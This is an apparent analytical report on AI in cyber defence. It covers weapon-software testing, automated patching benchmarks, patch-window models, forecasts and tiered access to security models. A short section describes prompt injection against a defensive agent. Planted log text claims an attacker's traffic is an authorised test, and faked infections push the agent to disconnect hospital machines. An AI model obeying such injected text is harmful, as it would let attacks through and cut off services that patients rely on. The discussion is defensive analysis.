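In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to buy software for weapons mainly through the "software acquisition pathway". The pathway uses shorter requirements documents and lets programmes deliver software in small steps, so a team can make a repair without waiting for a whole new version of the weapon. In November the department published a broader strategy for delivering weapons faster, and Congress passed its own reforms soon afterwards.

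DOT&E also plans to combine the tests that the contractor, the developers and the operational testers have traditionally run separately, one after another, and to build diagnostics into software, so that problems show up earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. The Software Fast Track, which the Pentagon started in 2025, is meant to shorten approval by using AI tools to review suppliers' security records. To judge it, one would need to know how long approval took before and after it was introduced, and how many serious flaws testers later found in the software it let through.

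The early measurements are mixed. Some come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of staff cuts at DOT&E.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Large programmes in GAO's review using the software pathway | None, 2025 review | 3, 2026 review |
| Rapid-development programmes that did or planned key cyber assessments on time | 3 of 12, 2025 review | 4 of 19, 2026 review |
| Systems that DOT&E judged survivable | 40 of 132, fiscal years 2016–24 | 6 of 12, fiscal year 2025 |
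| Programmes on DOT&E's oversight list | 265, fiscal year 2024 | 173, fiscal year 2025 |
| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | 89, May 2025 | 45, January 2026 |

The first two rows provide little evidence about the reforms of November 2025, because GAO gathered much of its information within a few months of them or earlier. The older process was not improving quickly, though. GAO reported low figures for rapid-development programmes, and it found that fewer major programmes than the year before had completed cyber assessments before the decisions those assessments were meant to inform. If a programme tests late and finds a flaw, it may have to delay the weapon or accept the flaw.

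The share of survivable systems rose from 30% to 50%, but this is weak evidence of progress. If the true rate were still 30%, a group of 12 would contain six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. DOT&E also tests different systems each year, and survivability includes resistance to missiles and jamming as well as cyberattack. Of the six systems that fell short, four were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

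Even these results may miss some flaws. DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal year 2025. One limitation it listed was that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers.

Cyber tests can also come late. The Air Force began operational testing of its KC-46A tanker in May 2019 but did not complete the last planned cyber tests until December 2024. It approved the F-15EX fighter for full-rate production in June 2024, seven months after DOT&E reported that a production-representative version of the aircraft still needed cyber testing.

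Staff cuts could make such gaps more common. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to reduce its civilian workforce. Within a month, the office's cyber assessment programme went from ten authorised posts to five, though it was back to nine by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" that DOT&E can provide. DOT&E's oversight list is also shorter, partly because the office merged some entries and partly because it dropped some programmes from operational test oversight.

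Faster purchasing could shorten the time a weapon stays exposed to a known flaw. But with fewer independent testers, the department may also field weapons with new flaws faster and take longer to learn of those flaws.

The reforms also do less to secure the weapons that armed forces already have. In 2018 GAO found that the department had no permanent process for regularly checking the cybersecurity of weapons in service, even though their software becomes obsolete and new risks appear. DOT&E's 2026 report still recommended that programmes collect cyber data on weapons after delivery.

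## How much of the defenders' work can AI do?

People have done most patching and modernisation by hand, and AI could make some of it much faster. Defenders have to find and confirm flaws; write, test and install patches; watch for intruders; and sometimes rebuild whole systems. How much time AI saves depends on whether it can do the slowest of these jobs.

### What automated systems could do in 2025

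In August 2025, DARPA, a US military research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which tested systems that automatically find and patch software vulnerabilities. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and their systems had to run for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for using language models.

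The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including cURL. They wrote most of the flaws for the competition, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. To prove that a flaw was real, a system had to produce an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A proof earned up to two points and a working patch up to six. Systems lost points for slow or inaccurate submissions.

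Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25. All these totals combine the systems' results, so someone using a single system would have found fewer flaws.

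DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, such as proof of a flaw without a patch for it, so the average cost of about $152 per task is not the cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of a patch, because the total includes all the searching and several teams often patched the same flaw.

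Some systems failed for ordinary engineering reasons, including those that came second and third, which stopped working partway through the final. When Zhang and colleagues later tried simpler tools under ideal conditions, a fuzzer triggered 34 of the 63 flaws, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly patched 33. They concluded that a system applying such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

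### Finding and confirming flaws

After the final, DARPA offered the teams bonuses for using their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stronger models can find far more. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'.

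AI can confirm many of these flaws itself, for example by showing that an input crashes the program every time. A flaw that lets a nurse open another ward's records is harder to confirm, because the program runs normally and someone has to know which records the nurse is allowed to see.

The DARPA systems were less reliable when they had to judge a flaw without such a proof. The organisers gave them 13 warnings of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, five of them false. One system judged 10 of the 13 correctly, and another judged 9 correctly. People still decide which confirmed flaws deserve a maintainer's time, which is partly why so many of Anthropic's findings have not yet reached maintainers.

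### Writing a patch that repairs the cause

A patch can stop a program from crashing and still leave the flaw in place. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They ran each patched program on the input that had caused the original crash, then on related inputs that triggered the same flaw. They also checked that the program still did its normal work by comparing it with a copy they had repaired correctly. The table shows six of the agents, including the top three DARPA systems running on 2026 models.

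| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (first in DARPA's final) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (second) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (third) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

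Even for the best agent, about four in ten of the patches that stopped the original crash were wrong or incomplete.

One of their examples, from an older set of flaws, is in a version of the programming language Ruby. When a command has many arguments, one part of the program should pack them into a list for another part to read. Because of a wrong number in the code, the first part sometimes didn't, and the second part then read memory it should not have. The developers corrected the number, whereas an AI agent added a check where the program crashed. With the agent's fix, a similar command could still crash the program, and other commands could silently give wrong results.

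*PatchBench* is harder than everyday patching, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed. But raising the spending limit of $5 per flaw as much as fivefold barely helped with the difficult cases, and 67 of the 213 flaws were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

Newer models seem to write better patches. With the same agent software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. However, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) found that newer models got better at stopping crashes but only marginally better at passing the original developers' tests, though much of the work used Claude models from 2025.

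### Who knows what the program should do?

Le and colleagues describe a flaw in a PHP function that lists the values between two limits. Giving the function a number and an empty list crashed PHP. One possible patch rejects anything that isn't text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects a mixture of numbers and text that PHP should accept, so it could break working websites. The developers' patch came with a new test for that mixture. An AI agent working on a new flaw would not have such a test until somebody decided how the program should behave.

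Good tests make AI patches much easier to trust. *Vul4Py* (2026) gave agents 100 flaws in Python programs and tested whether each patch stopped an attack and kept the program working normally. The best agent produced 43 patches that passed, and people confirmed that 41 were correct. It failed on the other 57 flaws, but a maintainer would have known from the tests not to use those patches.

Developers can also filter patches more strictly. In DARPA's final, all the patches from the team Shellphish were correct, partly because its system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes. The winners got 84% of their patches right but earned about three times as many points for patches as Shellphish. Strict filtering was one reason for the gap, but Shellphish's system also had configuration problems.

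### Installing patches and watching for intruders

A US health official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Writing the patch in 45 minutes instead of two weeks would shorten the 491-day average by less than 3%.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists installing patches, monitoring and checking alerts among jobs that are hard to speed up. Several teams often have to coordinate, and a mistake can interrupt a service.

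AI might save more time by testing patches on an organisation's own equipment. The DARPA systems can check their patches automatically, which could help power companies and hospitals with highly customised machines. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that Theori, which came third in the final, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. Some organisations did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use it.

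Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success with medical devices. It had to build a new system for them because the devices' software usually comes as machine code, which is harder for AI to analyse than the code programmers write.

AI can also watch for intruders around the clock, as Hugging Face's agents did. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. But a faster warning helps less if a person still has to approve the response.

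### Keeping services running under attack

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 two-team matches, which gave 46 team results. In each match, the teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's.

| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
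|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders seemed to have a clear advantage only when they didn't also have to keep services running. Their success rate at patching was 54.3%, compared with the attackers' 28.3% at breaking in. If patching and breaking in were equally likely, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. When the defenders did have to keep services running, they often interrupted one by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

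This does not show that the two sides were equal. With only 46 results, the data are compatible with anything from a defensive lead of 14 percentage points to an offensive lead of 22. Fixing a flaw and breaking into a machine are also different tasks, and one may be easier than the other.

The matches were very different from attacks on real networks. Each lasted 15 minutes, and each team had a single Linux machine to protect. The defenders had full control of it, knew an attack was coming and could make changes without approval. Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches also work for the company that makes the agent software. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about attacks on companies, but the difficulty of keeping services running probably applies to companies too, since they have more to lose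 from an interruption than a contestant does.

### Preventing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can avoid some of this work by writing software in which certain flaws cannot occur. Programs in C and C++ can accidentally read or write memory outside the space meant for a piece of data, which is how Heartbleed exposed private information. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents nearly all these mistakes, either by rejecting the code before it runs or by stopping the program before the mistake happens.

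Google has written a growing share of Android's new code in Rust. Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025.

Google found about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws in Rust than in the same amount of C and C++ code. It also withdrew Rust changes a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of program that developers choose to write in Rust. The protection is also imperfect, as *Rust in Android* describes a memory-safety flaw in Rust code that Google caught before release.

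Google concentrated on new code and left much of the old code in place. This makes sense if years of use and repair have already removed most of the old code's flaws, but the case for rewriting old code would be stronger if AI keeps finding flaws like the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. Rust also does not prevent most vulnerabilities other than memory-safety flaws, and these made up more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025.

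Formal verification can rule out more kinds of flaw. Programmers write a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. A proof that a web server never reads beyond the end of a message would have ruled out Heartbleed.

Such proofs have taken a huge amount of work. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years, and at that rate a program of a million lines would take about 2,300.

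AI could reduce the work of proving software correct, and this is safer than having it write patches. A wrong patch can pass all its tests, but a small, well-tested program can check every step of a proof that a language model proposes. If the proof is wrong, the program rejects it and the attempt wastes only computing time.

People still have to write the right specification. If it leaves out the rule that only a patient's own doctors may open the patient's file, a perfect proof will not stop other staff from opening it. The proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware, and programmers may have to repair the proof whenever they change the code.

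### Rewriting old programs

AI might make it affordable to move old programs into safer languages. The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, have reported an AI-led port of 535,496 lines in 11 days. The figures are their own, and Bun belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. The speed also does not show how many new flaws the port introduced.

Bun was a good candidate for such a port because it is a modern program with many automated tests, and people who know the code still work on it. It also aims to behave like Node.js, an older program for the same job, so developers can often look up the right result.

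A government benefits system written in COBOL may have none of these advantages. AI tools can explain COBOL and translate it into languages such as Java, but a translation can look right and still change people's payments. Suppose a claimant should receive two-thirds of £100 a week. COBOL normally drops the extra digits and pays £66.66, while a new program that rounds would pay £66.67. For a million claimants, the difference would be £520,000 a year. Somebody has to check whether the law requires rounding and whether the original programmer meant to drop the digits.

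The agency can run both programs on past claims and compare the results. This should catch the rounding error quickly, but it could miss a rare rule like the one for certain widows. If the rule affects one claim in 100,000, a random sample of 20,000 claims has an 82% chance of including none that involve it. Testing every claim from the past ten years would be much better, if the agency has kept them.

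A translated program can match the old program's results and still be insecure. If the old program never checked which clerks may change a payment, a faithful translation will not check either.

### Can automated defence make things worse?

The National Academies warn that defensive AI tools may add vulnerabilities to the systems they are supposed to protect, and that attackers may exploit the tools' automated decisions.

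One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. An attacker who cannot log in to a hospital's website may still be able to send it a request that ends up in its logs. The request could claim that all traffic from the attacker's address is an authorised test. If the AI agent reading the logs treats this claim as true, it may ignore the attack.

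An attacker could also fake an infection on the pharmacy's computers to make the agent disconnect them. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can only suggest patches to a programmer is much less dangerous than one that can change every machine in the hospital.

Automatic updates can cause harm without any attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

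A simple calculation shows how long it is worth testing a patch while the flaw stays open. Suppose $t$ days of testing would catch any fault in a patch. Let $b$ be the chance that the patch is faulty and $C$ the cost of installing a faulty one. Let $a$ be the daily chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw and $H$ the harm it would do. Testing is worthwhile only if

$$bC>atH,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t<\frac{bC}{aH}.$$

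If 2% of patches are faulty, a faulty one costs $100,000, and a $1 million attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each day, an organisation can justify testing a patch for up to two days. If AI raises the daily chance of attack to 1%, the limit falls to about five hours. But if the organisation also switches to AI-written patches and 20% of those are faulty, the limit returns to two days.

Organisations can lower $C$ by installing a patch on a few machines first, so that a fault interrupts only those. CrowdStrike sent its update to all its customers at once.

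## How long could the attackers' lead last?

Even if AI writes every patch within an hour, the attackers' lead could end within weeks for a phone and last for decades at a tax agency. To compare such cases, let $T_A$ be the date when attackers can use a new capability, and $T_D(s)$ the date when owners have hardened a share $s$ of the targets. The length of the transitional window is then

$$W(s)=T_D(s)-T_A .$$

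The attackers' lead is negative if defenders finish first. Its length also depends on the attacker, since an intelligence agency may have a capability months before ordinary criminals do.

The choice of $s$ can affect the window's length more than anything else. In August 2026 a security advisory warned of a flaw in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that an attacker using AI began building exploits four days later and broke into the first victim in under four hours. Suppose PaperCut's customers patched at the pace Qualys measured for exploited flaws, counting from the advisory. The window would last between three days and three and a half weeks for half the machines, about nine months for 90%, and more than a year for 95%.

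A low value of $s$ may be enough to describe the typical company, but a government that wants every hospital to stay open has to look at the last few percent.

### From cloud services to weapons

When attackers exploit a flaw, they now start so soon after its disclosure that their window lasts nearly as long as the repair takes. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, and the average time from disclosure to attack was three days, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The table therefore gives repair times. The server figures use Microsoft's data, as reported in Cybernews' *Exploited vulnerabilities reveal hackers' push for control*.

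| Target | Half hardened | 90% hardened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Hours to days | Days | Rough estimate. The provider patches for all customers at once |
| Browsers and phones | About a week | About a month | Rough estimate for devices that update automatically and still have support |
| Ordinary company servers | Over a month (Windows), over ten weeks (Linux) | About nine months | Measured. The 90% figure is from Qualys and covers all kinds of machine |
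| Industrial equipment | Six months | Eleven months | Estimate for a plant with one shutdown a year and a patch ready to install |
| Government mainframes and other legacy systems | Seven years | 23 years | Extrapolated from 65 US systems, for full modernisation |
| Weapons, patching | Six months | Over eight months | Estimate for a ship, with three months of testing and a port visit every six months |
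| Weapons, new design | 11–12 years to the first usable version | Longer | Measured and planned averages for large US programmes |

The estimates for industrial equipment and ships are optimistic, because they hold only if a patch exists and engineers install it at the first opportunity. Those for legacy systems may be pessimistic, since an agency can isolate an old system long before replacing it.

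Even measured patching times differ by source. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reports that the credit rating company Moody's puts the median time to patch an exploited flaw at 87 days, about twice Verizon's 43. One likely reason is that Moody's counts flaws that are still open, while Verizon's median seems to cover only completed fixes.

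Ordinary office computers could be updated much faster. In July, Microsoft advised organisations to delay Windows updates by less than three days, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). In Microsoft's own data, workstations take a median of about two weeks to update.

Attackers also concentrate on some of the equipment that is slowest to be patched. An executive at the software company Ivanti, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), says that 44% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in remote access tools, IT management tools and edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet. According to Cybernews, network appliances can remain unpatched for more than a year. A company's average patching speed could therefore look good while the equipment that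 attackers try first remains unpatched.

### When windows overlap

A stronger model may find flaws that its predecessor missed, giving attackers a new window even if defenders have finished the earlier repairs. Something similar happened on a small scale with PHP. According to Cloudflare, the project published an advisory two days after the emergency patch about a related flaw that affected fully patched versions, and the fix had to wait for the next regular release. A known flaw can also give attackers a new window if a model turns it from a curiosity into a working attack.

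If a new capability arrives every $k$ months and each repair takes $m$ months, the average number of open windows settles at

$$\frac{m}{k}.$$

If a new capability arrives every four months and defenders need two months for repairs, attackers are ahead for the first two months of each cycle, or half of the time.

If repairs take twelve months, a second window opens in month 4 and a third in month 8. The first closes in month 12, just as a fourth opens, and from then on three are always open. Attackers therefore have a permanent lead, even though defenders finish every repair on schedule and no window lasts longer than a year.

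The value of that lead depends on how many new flaws each model finds, and it can shrink even while windows overlap if the flaws are running out. If every model finds 100 new flaws, attackers always have 300 to use once three windows are open. But if each finds half as many as the last (100, then 50, then 25), the number of usable flaws peaks at 175 in month 8, then falls to about 88 in month 12 and about 44 in month 16.

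The example also assumes that defenders can work on three windows as quickly as on one. If the same few engineers do all the repairs, each repair takes longer as the work piles up, and the windows overlap more. Microsoft fixed 83 flaws in March 2026 and 1,411 in October, according to ITHome's *微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞* (2026). A single Windows update contains many fixes, so customers did not have 17 times as much to install. They may have had more to test, though, since each fix is another change that could break something.

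### Forecasts, with and without dates

Most people who expect defenders to win in the end do not say when. The National Academies concluded in June 2026 that AI would favour attackers in the near term, because it shortens an attacker's work more easily than a defender's. The challenge of the "next several years" would be to speed up the move to a better position for defenders. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes Paul England, a co-author, as saying that the central task is to "shorten the interval between these two regimes". Defenders could eventually run AI continuously against an up-to-date picture of their own systems, which attackers would find hard to copy. This depends on sustained investment and coordination, and the forecast has no end date, so it is hard to prove wrong.

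The National Academies also compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. They conclude that such gaps can last a long time and narrow only when organisations have a reason to care about security. Flaws in Windows were very easy to find around 2001 and much harder to find by 2016. If the comparison is fair, the attackers' lead could last a decade or more. Neither side had AI then, so the lead could be shorter this time because defenders can use it, or longer because attackers can.

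In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), an interview from October, former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel describes the PHP flaws as the beginning of "a pretty chaotic period". Asked about the next two or three years, which run to late 2028 or 2029, he hopes that makers will check software with AI before releasing it, so that new products contain fewer flaws. This would help only organisations that replace their old software. Microsoft also foresees a "multi-year period" in which known but unpatched flaws pile up, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

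On Bruce Schneier's view, the stages come in a different order, with the attackers' lead falling between two periods that favour defenders. In April, he wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security) that defenders had the advantage for the moment, because AI finds a flaw more easily than it finds and exploits one. He expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models became public, but thought nobody could predict exactly when. He and Raghavan also thought defence would probably win eventually. By September he had an example of the defenders' advantage shrinking. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch was public, working from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about.

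A second group of forecasts expects a lasting divide in which only strong organisations become safer. Murphy and Stone argue that cheap attacks make neglected companies worth attacking. Lennart Maschmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, expects small and medium-sized companies to be the most attractive targets, while security companies with data from many clients can train the best defensive models.

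Some organisations already fix flaws much faster than others. The security company Detectify found that public bodies among its customers fixed 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 46.2% for consumer brands, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). Repair times also seem to be rising for some groups and falling for others. The median in Verizon's data rose in 2025, but at organisations that pay the company Synack to test their security, the mean fell from 63 days to 38, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Verizon's and Synack's figures are the companies' own, and their methods differ.

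Others expect a permanent contest. The Cipher Brief argues that offence will keep improving and defenders will have to keep investing to match it. This implies that windows of attacker advantage will continue to overlap and that new models will keep finding flaws. Even Daniel, who is fairly hopeful, does not think safer new software will solve the problem.

Some of the most alarming forecasts cover only the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described a small conference in October where many participants predicted that advanced AI would make the internet a "severely hostile place" within 6 to 12 months. Some feared that people would have to assume that attackers controlled any phone connected to the internet. Mowshowitz recommends easy, basic precautions as insurance and advises against panic. In The Week's *PHP*, a columnist for The Atlantic predicts that by 2027 the PHP scare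 may seem "normal, or even tame".

Some people think the alarm is exaggerated. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Help Net Security that AI-driven discovery has exploded, but that a similar explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. But investigators may not be able to tell whether attackers used AI, as with the intrusion at Britain's benefits department.

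### What has happened since October 2026

Microsoft's report estimated that a record 72,000 vulnerabilities would be catalogued in 2026, but the count had already reached about 95,000 by 10 November, according to Krebs on Security.

The number of exploited flaws has barely risen. CISA had added 217 to its list by the same date, a pace of about 250 a year, compared with about 240 in 2025. Attackers were known to be using only one of the nearly 1,100 flaws Microsoft fixed in November. This is good evidence for Beek's view, although CISA will add some flaws only after somebody notices the attacks.

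But attackers can do more damage without using more flaws. CISA's list would not show this, because it counts a flaw once however many victims it has. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly use known, unfixed weaknesses, "just with much greater speed and scale". The PaperCut campaign compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, though the attackers gained control of the whole network at only 12 identified organisations.

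In mid-November Google reported finding a server with a system called exploit_agent, which compared programs before and after a patch, worked out the flaw, and attacked sites that had not updated. Google's researchers had never seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in with no human involved, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The server held stolen data, but Eurasia Review notes that Google did not show that every exploit worked or that every intrusion was fully automatic. The discovery weakens the claim that AI-driven exploitation is mostly hypothetical, but it is little evidence of how common such attacks are.

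Lee's *PHP vulnerabilities* calls the PHP episode the most significant victory for defenders so far in the AI era, because researchers found the flaws and prepared a fix before any known disaster. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. But many sites still run PHP versions without regular support, so the episode fits the forecast of a lasting divide rather better than that of a short disturbance for everyone.

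None of these forecasts has failed yet. The conference participants' forecast comes due between April and October 2027, and Daniel's comes due later. For now, a lasting divide has the most evidence behind it, because surveys already show large differences between organisations. It is much less certain that those differences will persist once AI tools become cheap and easy to install.

### How to tell that a window is closing

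Counting the flaws found or the patches issued does not show how many flaws remain. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quotes a claim that in a single month people found 3% of all the critical flaws ever recorded. As with the jump in Firefox's count, this could mean that few flaws remain or that many do.

The National Academies say there is no widely accepted way to track what AI can do in attack or defence. Some measurements would still be informative, particularly if somebody repeated them in the same way every few months:

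| Measurement | Latest figure | Change if the window is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws still open after a year, per machine (Qualys) | 9.0%, up from 5.1% a year earlier | Falls |
| Serious flaws that public bodies fix within 90 days (Detectify) | 8.3% | Rises towards other sectors |
| Model cost of a new Linux kernel exploit (OpenAI) | About $1,280 | Rises, even with better models |
| Serious flaws that a stronger model finds in code an earlier one has searched | No regular series | Falls |
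| Organisations broken into through a flaw that already had a patch | No reliable count | Falls |

The cost of an exploit is a useful measure because it reflects both better models and better software. It was still falling between July and October, so that window was not closing. The search of repaired code is the most direct test of whether flaws are running out. Firefox 160, released in November, fixed almost 100 catalogued flaws, far fewer than the 271 that Mythos Preview helped find for Firefox 150. The drop is mildly encouraging, but one catalogue entry can cover several bugs, and Mozilla may have searched less hard.

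Patching times also don't count protection put in place before the patch is installed. In May, researchers used Claude Code to turn a patch for Drupal, a program for building websites, into a working attack in 51 minutes, with one human intervention. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a commentary on that experiment, proposes measuring how long an organisation takes to reduce the risk as well as how long it takes to patch. If a company blocks the vulnerable page after one hour and installs the patch after 30 days, its time to patch is 30 days, but attackers who need that page have only an hour. Cloudflare says its filters for the PHP flaws were running about nine hours before the public announcement, including for non-paying customers.

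## Does giving defenders the strongest models first help?

Most of defenders' delays begin only once both sides have the same AI model. An AI company can therefore use early defensive access to give defenders a head start. In the window formula, defenders harden their systems sooner, so $T_D(s)$ is earlier, while $T_A$ doesn't change.

### Differential access

In June 2025, ten months before Project Glasswing, a proposal for "differential access" set out how a company might do this. It describes three approaches, depending on how dangerous the model is:

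- "Promote access" suits models that add little to what attackers already have. The company releases them widely and helps defenders take them up.
- "Manage access" means sorting users into tiers. A major software maker might get the model with few safeguards, and the general public with many.
- "Deny by default" is for models that could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get them, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

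The company would score the model's skills in each area from 0 to 6, where 6 means the skill of a well-resourced state, and judge the danger by the highest score.

It would then choose defenders by asking how much harm a break-in would do and whether the organisation could use the model safely and well. "Keystone defenders" such as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business rank high on both. Independent researchers are less important as targets, but they can quickly use a model to find flaws in software everybody relies on. Because they are numerous and hard to supervise, they would probably be among the first to lose access if models became much more dangerous.

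A break-in at a power company or water utility could do enormous harm, but many of these organisations have old equipment, strict rules, isolated networks and few people who understand AI. The proposal warns that they will not manage to adopt these models on their own, and recommends giving access to the companies that supply and monitor their equipment. The owner of a very dangerous model could also keep the model to itself and run test attacks on behalf of the utilities.

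A utility may also need something other than a better tool for finding flaws. The proposal attributes all five of the well-known infrastructure attacks it examines mainly to bad settings. Colonial Pipeline, for example, had not required a second proof of identity for remote access.

### Who got access in 2026

Glasswing began with about 50 partners, which was close to "deny by default". In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Many maintain software that other organisations use. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

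Anthropic chose the partners itself, and organisations had spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new partners, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it chose well. Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them.

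OpenAI started by giving more people access to a weaker model. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its trusted-access programme, according to TestingCatalog. In August it expanded Daybreak, its suite of security tools and models for defenders, and divided access into two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic replaced its own programmes with three tiers in October. The table shows the current rules, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help page.

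| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Anthropic, with a target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised test attacks and building exploits | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
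| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Anthropic together with the US government, with no target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing and vulnerability research | OpenAI |

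Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access. All three of Anthropic's tiers include its Mythos models, so an independent researcher can now use a model that only about 200 organisations had in June, but with more safeguards than those organisations have.

The lower tiers can be very restrictive. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, carried out 95.0%. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they leave out the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for. But somebody who needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious will get little help from Blue.

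OpenAI is stricter still with its newest models. Blue members normally get GPT-6 Astra with the same safeguards as the public, unless their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, roughly as the 2025 proposal predicted for independent researchers.

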